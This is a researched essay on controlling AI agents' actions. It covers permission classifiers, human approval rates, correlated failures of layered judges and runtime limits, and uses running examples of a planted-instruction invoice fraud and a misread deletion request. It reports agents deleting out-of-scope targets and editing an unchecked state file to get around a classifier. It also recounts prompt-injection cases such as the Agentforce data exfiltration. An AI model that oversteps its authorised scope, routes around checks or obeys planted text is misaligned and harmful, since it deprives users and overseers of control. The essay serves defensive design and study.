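Permission is hardest to judge when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may act on. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous requests to delete old branches and files, cancel jobs or restart services. Each task had a fixed list of permitted targets. Auto mode allowed 81 per cent of the actions on targets outside the list.

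Some of these actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file recording the system's state, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

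Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks on newer software. The judge missed 54 per cent of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. A stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code, and appeared to help Claude Code only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software counts as a block.

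The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so neither the agent nor the judge had been given them. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete stale files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the judges' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and false alarms also fell. When the agents reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

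This problem applies to the office assistant's mistake on Tuesday, because the second judge reads the same "clear out the old accounts" and knows no more than the assistant about what the manager meant. It can still notice that the request is vague and the deletion is permanent, and insist on asking first. Anthropic's instructions call for this, but the two studies suggest that model judges often fail to do it.

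A judge may also not know what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the judge a short report of the effects, and restores the earlier state if the judge rejects the command. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with this system and in at least 14.8 per cent with each of six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command called, the figures were 7.8 per cent and at least 35.3 per cent. The method suits actions that software can undo, so the assistant could test a deletion this way but not a bank transfer.

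### Human approval has an error rate too

For years, the normal safeguard was to ask a person, but Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. The approval rate was 93 per cent in Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode and 97 per cent in its August 2026 figures. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless, since most of the actions are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when the question seems worth their attention.

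Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had run.

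Those testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Smaller studies by outsiders found people more careful, but still unreliable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5 per cent. A display that linked those steps to their combined consequence reduced it to 24.2 per cent, but its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long with the better displays as with the conventional prompt. In real use, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe, so people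 have less reason to stay alert.

Letting a model choose which actions to show people doesn't remove the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and correctly passed all seven to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 36 per cent of the group let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

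Yan asked a third group to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent tried to act. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that people approve so much because, once they delegate a task, they stop asking whether an action is safe and start asking whether the work is done. The prompts are often no help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products in use show a raw command on a single line. There are also too many prompts. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had switched to approving everything automatically,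 and 31 involved prompts that didn't reveal what the command would do.

These habits also affect how developers should measure model judges. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a considered preference. OpenAI counted every denial of a user-approved action as an error in its 0.9 per cent figure, but some of those denials may have been right.

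Fewer prompts should help if they are the right ones. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the Monday payment, a prompt reading "Pay Marsh Print £1,840?" would be nearly useless, because the manager expects to make that payment. The prompt would have to show that the account differs from the one the firm paid last time.

### Whether the same text can defeat both judges

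A judge that is itself a language model shares the weaknesses that make the agent vulnerable. If its input includes the attacker's text, that text may mislead it too. Trębacz and colleagues report that attacks by people and by automated tools sometimes misled auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved.

Hiding tool outputs from the judge avoids this, but it also removes information the judge sometimes needs. Anthropic argues that its classifier rarely needs the outputs, because sending a file of passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted it. That works for passwords, but not for the Marsh Print invoice. The honest payment and the fraudulent one differ only in the account number, and nothing in the manager's request shows which number belongs to Marsh Print. Without the invoice, the judge has to allow both payments or block both. Showing it the invoice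 doesn't solve the problem, because account 9026 is printed there next to the attacker's instructions. In either case, the judge would need the supplier's real account number from a record that the attacker can't change.

Yang and colleagues measured, in a simpler setting, how much judges miss when they can't see tool outputs. Some of their agents cancelled computing jobs by number, and only earlier tool outputs showed whose jobs they were. Even when the user's limits were stated, judges missed 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations without those outputs, compared with 4 per cent with them. The outputs contained no planted attacks, so the study doesn't show how much safety the judges would lose by reading hostile ones.

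Anthropic responds to the worry about deception by arguing that an attacker has to defeat two layers. The injected text must first get past the probe, then steer the agent into an action that looks both safe and in line with the user's request to a classifier that isn't shown the text. Doing both is harder than doing either one, but how much harder depends on whether the layers tend to fail on the same cases.

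To find out whether two layers fail independently, an evaluator has to record the result of each layer on each case. If the failures are independent, the second layer will catch the same share of the cases the first missed as it catches overall. Anthropic's study of testers allows this calculation for a person placed behind auto mode. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 that auto mode missed, but they blocked 6. Adding the person would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943.

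The results in *SEAM* support the same conclusion for a model that reviews its own actions. In all five set-ups, the reviewer missed a larger share of the harmful actions the agent took than of harmful actions in general. In the most cautious set-up, it missed 12 per cent of the former and 3 per cent of the latter. Such a reviewer is still worth having, but it would miss more in use than its overall miss rate suggests.

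Anthropic has published no such case-by-case count for its probe and classifier. In a test it commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the extra layers had almost nothing to catch. A more useful test would start from injections that have already hijacked the agent and count how many each layer stops. It should also use attacks written to defeat both layers together, because a real attacker would try to do the same.

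## The third view: enforce limits that do not depend on the model's judgement

Training and review both make wrong actions rarer. Supporters of the third view assume that some will happen anyway, and want ordinary software to limit the damage whatever the model has read or decided. A payment tool that refuses to send more than £4,000 in a day is a simple example. The argument for such limits has three premises and a conclusion:

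1. An agent makes very many tool calls.
2. A small share of those calls will be wrong.
3. Some wrong calls are irreversible.
4. So something other than the judgement that failed has to bound the worst outcome.

### How well the premises hold

Agents often make hundreds of calls in a single task, but most of these only read information, and the argument depends on the number of calls that could do serious harm. If the office assistant pays 1,000 invoices a year, it will take ten years to make 10,000 payments. A bank whose customers all use such assistants might handle that many in a morning. The premise is therefore strongest for whoever is responsible for many agents at once.

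The evidence so far suggests that some calls will be wrong, and testing could hardly prove otherwise. If n attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. In Anthropic's test of auto mode, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, so the true rate may still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would cover only attacks like the ones they tried.

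Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force by a panel of experts, made the same complaint about "tiger teams", groups that tested computers by trying to break into them. A team that got in had found a flaw. A team that failed had learned only that nobody knew whether the system was secure. (No known team had failed yet.)

Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on how a firm runs its operations. Deleting the bookkeeping folder is permanent only if nobody kept a backup, and a firm that sends its payments out each evening can cancel them in the afternoon. So part of the argument no longer applies if a firm makes more of its agent's actions reversible, though it can't do this for disclosures.

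The conclusion also depends on the worst outcome being intolerable. If an agent can only add calendar entries, the user can tolerate a wrong one and correct it. The argument is about high-stakes actions, but even there a company may accept some losses, as card companies accept some fraud.

### How small failure rates add up

If each call goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one ordinary mistake in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula given earlier for repeated attacks. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 calls is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent.

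| Failure rate per call | 1,000 calls | 10,000 calls | 1,000,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If each call independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 1/p calls is about 63 per cent when 1/p is large. If a model becomes a hundred times more reliable but makes a hundred times as many calls, its users face about the same chance of a failure as before. Better training reduces that chance only if the failure rate per call falls faster than the number of calls grows. This may happen for a while, since OpenAI cut one failure rate roughly eighteenfold in two months, but companies will probably also give a more reliable agent more work.

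Real failures cluster. An agent that has misunderstood which files are old may delete the wrong ones all afternoon. Compared with independent failures, clustering lowers the chance of having any failure, but the expected number is still n × p.

### What a payment cap changes

A cap has no effect on how often the model is wrong. It changes how much each mistake can cost. Suppose the office assistant makes 1,000 payments a year, 1 in 1,000 goes to a fraudster, and each of those takes the £40,000 that the firm usually keeps in its account. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/1,000 × £40,000, or £40,000 a year. The table compares a model that is ten times more reliable with a cap of £4,000 on each day's payments:

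| | Failure rate | Loss from one failure | Chance of any failure in a year | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | £40,000 | 63% | £40,000 |
| Better model | 1 in 10,000 | £40,000 | 10% | £4,000 |
| Cap | 1 in 1,000 | £4,000 | 63% | £4,000 |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | £4,000 | 10% | £400 |

The better model and the cap reduce the expected loss equally, but they leave the firm with different risks. With the better model alone, the firm has a one in ten chance each year of losing everything in its account, which might put it out of business. With the cap alone, it will probably lose £4,000 during the year, which is painful but survivable. This is why supporters of limits talk about the worst outcome more than the average one.

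The cap has to apply to the day's total, because an attacker could get around a cap on single payments by instructing the agent to make ten payments of £4,000. Even a daily cap would not stop the Monday fraud. The tampered Marsh Print invoice is for £1,840, the same amount as the genuine one, so any cap that lets the firm pay its printer would also allow the fraudulent payment. Stopping that payment requires a different limit, such as checking the account number against a list of approved suppliers.

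### When the attacker chooses the input

The failure rate p is an average over the inputs the model meets, although the arithmetic so far treats it as a fixed property of the model. If p(x) is the chance of failure on input x, and w(x) is the share of inputs that are x, then p is the sum of w(x) × p(x) over all inputs. An attacker ignores those proportions and sends whichever available input has the highest p(x).

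An agent's average failure rate can be far lower than an attacker's success rate. Suppose that out of 10,000 emails, one hijacks the agent half the time and the rest are harmless. The average failure rate is 1 in 20,000, but an attacker who has found that one email succeeds half the time. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But it also describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in 50 per cent of tests when the user asked for research on the day's mail.

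The average is also misleading when many firms run the same model. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the office assistant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying a fraudster on any given day. On average, one firm a day loses money. If the failures are independent, a bad day means four or five victims. If every copy of the model reacts to a planted text in the same way, no firm loses money on almost all days, but on one day in 10,000 they all do. An attacker who has found a text that works can also choose when to use it against all the firms.

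Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their instructions differ and their outputs are partly random. If they share a weakness, a cap of £4,000 at each firm reduces the loss on the worst day from £400 million to £40 million. Each firm survives, but the bank or the model's supplier may still face an enormous bill. It would therefore need its own limit, such as a hold on payments when many customers suddenly pay the same new account.

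### When a second layer multiplies the protection

A second model is also "something other than the judgement that failed", so the argument as stated would allow an approval classifier to enforce the limits. Many supporters of the third view reject this. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that ordinary code must do the check, because a second language model asked whether an action looks dangerous has the same vulnerability as the first.

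Developers can hide the attacker's text from the judge, as Anthropic does, but the agent and the judge may still fail on the same cases. If an agent fails with probability p and a judge misses a share q of wrong actions, the chance that both fail is p × q only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, it is p times the share of the agent's wrong actions that the judge misses.

For example, an agent might take a wrong action once in 1,000 calls, and the judge might miss 1 wrong action in 100. If their failures are independent, a wrong action gets past the judge once in 100,000 calls. If the judge misses half of the agent's wrong actions because both misread the same vague request, the rate is 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. If the judge misses all of them, the rate is 1 in 1,000, the same as with no judge.

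A cap in ordinary software also has a failure rate. Someone may write the code badly, type an extra zero into the limit, or leave the agent another way to access the bank. A persuasive invoice or a vague request doesn't make any of these errors more likely, so multiplying the failure rates is much more plausible for accidents.

An attacker can exploit unrelated weaknesses together. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which O'Reilly's article recounts. They planted text in an ordinary web form, and the agent that later processed the form sent customer data to an outside address. Salesforce kept a list of trusted destinations, but one of the listed domains had expired, and the researchers registered it again for about five dollars. The model's weakness and the expired domain had separate causes, but the attack used both.

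### The principles from computer security

Half a century ago, computer security had to stop relying on how systems behave on average. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel found the commercial systems of the time totally inadequate for that. The designers of those systems had assumed that any violation would be an accident, so the existing controls contained errors. A hostile user who could write programs would look for the input that broke those controls. The panel also concluded that designers had little chance of adding security to a finished system.

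Anderson's report is the usual source for the idea of the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and everything they might use. Every access must go through the monitor, the programs it checks must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify completely.

A payment cap can meet all three requirements if the assistant has no other way to pay, such as a browser logged in to the bank's website, and cannot edit the file where the cap is stored. The third requirement is the clearest difference between a runtime limit and a second judge. The cap's check only adds up the day's payments and compares the total with a limit, so a programmer can read every line of it. An approval classifier can meet the first two requirements, but nobody can yet inspect a model's billions of weights and establish what it will allow.

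Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. It offered eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. One of them, least privilege, gives each program and user only the access needed for the job. According to the paper, its main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", so it is useful even when there is no attacker. The assistant has to move former customers' files to archive them, but none of its tasks requires it to delete anything. Under least privilege, it would not have had permission to delete files, and Tuesday's call to delete the bookkeeping folder would have failed.

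Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that does many kinds of work. O'Reilly's article gives the example of a coding agent that summarises a file, writes code, runs it and queries company data, all in one session. A fixed set of permissions has to cover all four tasks throughout the session. The article proposes granting each permission for a single action and withdrawing it afterwards. Even that would not stop the Monday payment, because the manager asked the agent to pay invoices.

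Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. They distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer. If the harness approves Marsh Print once and reuses that approval, it will allow the payment to the new account. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. If the firm forgets to list an honest supplier, the payment fails and somebody complains. If it ​instead keeps a list of known fraudsters and forgets one, nobody notices until the money has gone.

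Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the "work factor", the effort an attacker needs to defeat a mechanism. Guessing a four-letter password takes at most 26^4, or 456,976, tries. Resistance that comes from training also has a work factor. At a failure rate of 0.21 per cent, an attacker needs about 480 independent tries on average. But they noted that some mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find an error in the implementation. A correctly written cap is one of these mechanisms, because it refuses a request for £40,000 however many times the attacker repeats it.

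### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced by any monitor. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it before it takes a forbidden step. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what has happened so far in the current run, not on what will happen later or how the program would have behaved in other circumstances.

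Call a run σ and its first i steps σ[..i]. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- There is a test that applies to each run by itself, and a program satisfies the policy exactly when all its runs pass.
- If a run τ fails the test, every continuation of τ fails too, so later good behaviour can't repair the violation.
- If a run σ fails, then some finite beginning σ[..i] already fails, so there is a definite moment at which the violation occurs.

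Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they say roughly that some bad thing never happens. Meeting them isn't enough, since the monitor must also be able to observe the relevant steps and prevent them. Applied to the office assistant, the result sorts policies like this:

| Policy | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No more than £4,000 leaves the account in a day | Yes | A running total identifies the payment that would break the rule |
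| The assistant sends no outside mail after opening the salary file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the file was opened |
| The assistant eventually pays every valid invoice | No | However long it has waited, it could still pay tomorrow |
| Outgoing mail reveals nothing about salaries | No | Testing this means comparing runs in which the salaries differ |
| The assistant does what the manager meant | No | The same calls can be right or wrong |

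A firm can sometimes replace a policy it can't enforce with a stricter one that it can. For example, it could block all outside mail after the assistant has opened the salary file. This keeps the salaries out of later outside mail, but it also blocks much harmless mail. Tracking where data came from allows more precise rules, as a later section explains.

The last row matters most for misread instructions. `delete_folder(path="Shared/Accounts 2019-2023")` is the right call if the manager wanted the folder gone and a serious mistake if not, and the sequence of calls looks the same either way. A monitor can enforce "the assistant never deletes bookkeeping", but only if someone wrote that rule before Tuesday. Runtime limits therefore move part of the judgement from the model to whoever writes the rules. That person writes them in advance, without being exposed to an attacker's text but also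 without knowing what the manager will ask for.

### Who holds this view now

This is close to the official position of government security agencies. David C recommends constraining what a system can do with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same input, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

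David C also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the firm can't pay its bills, so an assistant reading that stranger's email couldn't either. The rule would stop the Monday fraud, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any supplier whose invoice it had read, unless the manager or some separate component released the payment.

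Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends constraints that agents can't override. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. One of its scenarios resembles the office assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The fraud takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

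Until the technology matures, the agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the firm shouldn't let its assistant pay invoices at all. Besides hard limits, the agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, training against attacks, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy.

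OpenAI, the leading advocate of training, also accepts the core of the argument. Its March 2026 article recommends designing systems so that manipulation has a limited impact even when it succeeds. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI can't remove every source from an agent that reads the web, so it also guards the sinks. A mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. So OpenAI and the agencies mostly disagree about emphasis, and about how much an agent may do before the limits have been shown to work.

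The most prominent recent supporter of this view is Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" and to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Models can check each other, but he warns that one opaque model watching another produces "nested black boxes". He therefore argues that the controls on what a model can reach and do must be outside the model, an idea he traces to the security principles of the 1970s.

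Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that the list of seven principles also includes tamper-proof records and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells security software to companies, so it stands to gain if they follow this advice. An emergency brake is suited to harm that unfolds slowly. It might have interrupted an agent that was deleting files one by one, but the Monday payment took a single call, and the money was gone before anyone had a reason to stop the agent.

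*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) puts the same idea more formally, separating what induces an action from what authorises it. A user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice has authorised it to use whatever file name the search returns. If the search result also contains a request to send a copy elsewhere, that request may lead the agent to propose the action, but it can't authorise it. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the Marsh Print case, because the manager authorised the assistant to take account numbers from invoices, and 9026 is an account number on an invoice.

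### Limits on human staff

One objection is that companies already trust people with money and records, even though people also misread instructions and fall for fraud. It may therefore seem unfair to demand hard limits for a model that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

But companies limit what even trusted employees can do. OpenAI, for example, cites the refund caps placed on customer-service workers. Commenting on Nadella's proposal in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) observes that even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Companies set spending limits because they can't tell in advance which employee will make a mistake or get a call from a fraudster, and the limits don't imply that any employee is dishonest or stupid.

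Companies also separate duties, so that the person who adds a supplier's bank details isn't the person who releases payments. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same principle for computers, comparing it to a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. In the small firm, the assistant could prepare payments, and a bookkeeper could enter new account numbers after ringing the supplier on a known number. The tampered invoice would then have had to deceive the bookkeeper as well.

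Some suppliers of agents already work this way. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells banks a system for controlling agents, told Constantin (2026) in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* that agents in the company's deployments make recommendations and people approve anything significant. McNeil wouldn't discuss individual customers, so there is no way to tell how often those people catch an error.

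The objection has more force in small firms, many of which let one trusted manager pay every bill without a second signature. The manager could lose the job or face prosecution, knows the printer's owner personally, and will remember last year's attempted fraud. These are reasons to trust the manager without a cap, but they don't apply to a model.

Companies also can't apply every staff rule directly to agents. Requiring two clerks to approve a payment gives some protection because a fraudster has to deceive two different people. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions and adding a person when the stakes are high. But if those agents are copies of one model reading the same invoice, whatever deceives one will probably deceive the others, so the protection is closer to that of one clerk than two.

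## How permissions, sandboxes and per-call rules stop an action

After the model writes a tool call, the harness, the operating system and the service at the other end all handle it before it takes effect. A firm can place a limit at any of these points. The Monday payment, with the attacker's account number in it, shows what each limit can and can't do:

`pay_invoice(supplier="Marsh Print", account="...9026", amount=1840)`

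### The payment's route to the bank

The assistant needs a credential to pay anything. This is a secret string that the bank accepts as proof of permission. The easiest credential to set up works for everything the manager can do and never expires. A narrower one would allow payments but not loans or new accounts, and would expire after an hour. A draft proposal circulated through the IETF, the internet standards body (2026), argues for short-lived permissions of this kind. An agent acts with authority that a person has lent it for one purpose, so permissions attached to a fixed role don't suit it well. A narrow credential doesn't stop the Monday payment, and neither do the single-use permissions that O'Reilly's article proposes. But if the manager had asked only for a summary of the mail, the assistant would hold no payment credential, and the bank would refuse the payment that the planted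 instruction called for.

The harness can also keep an allow-list of tools the assistant may use. Such a list permits either every use of a tool or none, and `pay_invoice` has to be on Monday's list, so the call passes. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared such a filter with rules that also check a call's arguments, the values passed to the tool. On AgentDojo, more attacks succeeded with the filter than with the rules, and the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

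A rule on the call's arguments is the first limit that blocks this payment, because the fraud is in the account number. The harness compares that number with the one the firm has on record for Marsh Print and doesn't send the call because the two differ.

If the assistant can also run programs or open a browser, it may have another way to reach the bank. A sandbox closes such routes because its limits on files and the network apply to every program inside it. If the firm lets only the payment tool connect to the bank, the assistant can't respond to a refusal by making the same payment on the bank's website.

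A budget limits a running total of money, calls or time. The £4,000 daily cap is a budget, and £1,840 falls within it. Budgets are more useful against repeated actions. Databricks, which sells software for governing agents, points out that one email from a sales agent to a customer may be fine, but thousands suggest a compromise or a bug.

The firm can also delay the payment until the evening and, before it goes out, send the bookkeeper a list of any accounts the firm has never paid. Account 9026 is on Monday's list, so the bookkeeper can cancel the payment. The equivalent for files is a soft delete, which moves a folder to a bin and keeps it there for, say, thirty days. The assistant must not be able to empty the bin.

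### The payment rule written out

The rule on arguments and the daily budget fit into a few lines. The harness works down them and acts on the first that applies:

```
when the assistant calls pay_invoice(supplier, account, amount):
    if supplier is not in the supplier register:       refuse
    if account is not the registered account:          hold for the bookkeeper
    if amount is more than £2,500:                     hold for the manager
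    if paid_today + amount is more than £4,000:        refuse
    otherwise:      add amount to paid_today, then pay
```

The legitimate call, to account 4471, reaches the last line, and the harness makes the payment. The call with account 9026 stops at the second line. The harness takes the correct number from the register, so the invoice can't influence that comparison as long as the assistant can't edit the register.

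The harness holds the payment even if Marsh Print really has changed banks, because the rule doesn't detect attacks. The bookkeeper then has to ring the company.

### When the agent has misread its user

The same limits also stop some mistakes that involve no attacker, including Tuesday's:

| Limit | A misreading it stops | A misreading it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The assistant takes "accounts" to mean the bookkeeping, but can open only the customers' folder | It archives a current customer's files |
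| Tool allow-list | It takes "clear out" to mean "delete", but has no delete tool | It moves the bookkeeping into the archive |
| Argument rule | It reads £1,840 as £18,400 | It pays an invoice that the manager meant to dispute |
| Sandbox | It takes the live customer database for a test copy, but can't connect to it | It overwrites a file in its own working folder |
| Budget of 50 emails | It sends a reminder meant for one late payer to all 3,000 customers | The first 50 reminders |
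| Delay or soft delete | Any wrong payment or deletion that someone notices in time | One that nobody notices until the period ends |

Most of these limits work only if somebody foresaw roughly what might go wrong. A soft delete works without that foresight, so it is the best protection against the Tuesday deletion, but it doesn't help with a sent email.

### Who writes the rules

Traditionally, an expert writes the rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, but the agent might pick a colleague with the same name. When the agent attempts a transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is outside the verified family and, if so, makes the agent wait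 for the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The last option gives the decision back to the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the action is blocked.

Experts can't write a rule for every task a general assistant might get. Deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when the user wants a summary. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) therefore have a language model write new rules for each request before the agent starts. The model sees the request and some context that the developer trusts, such as staff email addresses and file names, but no message bodies. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rules let the agent send messages only from the user, to addresses at the firm, and with "urgent" in the subject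 line. They also forbade deleting anything. Google now uses the design in its platform for business agents, according to UMass Amherst (*Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*).

ClawGuard, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, built for the open-source agent OpenClaw, also derives its rules from the request before any tool runs. It adds two safeguards. The user reviews the rules before they take effect, and a fixed set of base rules overrides them. The base rules forbid reading stored passwords and keys, sending data to unapproved addresses, changing the agent's own configuration and running irreversible system commands. ClawGuard then checks each tool, file path and network address in a call against lists of what is allowed and forbidden:

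- If any of them is on a forbidden list, it blocks the call, even if an allowed list includes it too.
- If none is forbidden but at least one is on neither list, it asks the user.
- If all of them are on the allowed lists, the call goes ahead.

Rules written this early work poorly for the Monday payment. The manager's request contains no account numbers, so the model can't write a rule about them unless it also sees the supplier register. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the general problem, giving the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests. ClawGuard's lists cover tools, files and network addresses, so they would allow a payment to the wrong account at the right bank.

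Progent lets the rules change as the agent learns more, but makes it harder to loosen them than to tighten them. Its rules cover tool names and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set from the request alone and may propose a new set after each tool result. Call the current rules P, the proposed rules P′, and the set of tool calls that a set of rules allows A(P). Progent adopts the proposal automatically only if

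A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones forbade. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, does the check. Any other proposal needs approval. On Monday, the first rules would let the assistant read mail. A proposal to allow a payment to account 9026 would go to an approver, whatever the invoice had led the model to believe. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of proposals needed approval. The approver still has to recognise that the number is wrong.

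Deriving rules from the request is a weak defence against misreading it, because the model that writes the rules, like a second judge, has only the same vague request to work from. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous task can produce rules that are too permissive. Progent also lets an organisation, a developer and a user add permanent rules, in order of priority, that the model's rules cannot override. One such rule might forbid deleting bookkeeping. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantee then depends on how good the hand-written rules are.

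### Limits below the harness

The systems described so far check the tool calls that the model writes. But one call can start a program that opens files and connections of its own, which the harness may not see. Kashyap and colleagues therefore put their limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and the network. Their system, Argus, works like this:

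1. It records what the user typed. A language model lists the files and network addresses that the request names, and whether the user wants the agent to read, change, delete or contact each one. Ordinary code throws out any file or address that the request doesn't name, and any right to change or delete that its wording doesn't support.
2. The kernel lets routine operations proceed, such as reading files or editing them in the agent's working folder. It pauses operations that could do harm elsewhere, such as sending data, changing files outside the folder, or deleting files that existed before the session.
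3. A paused operation continues if the request or an administrator's list permits it. Otherwise a second language model judges whether it fits the request.
4. If the answer is no, Argus ends only the program that attempted the operation. The agent sees the failure and can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

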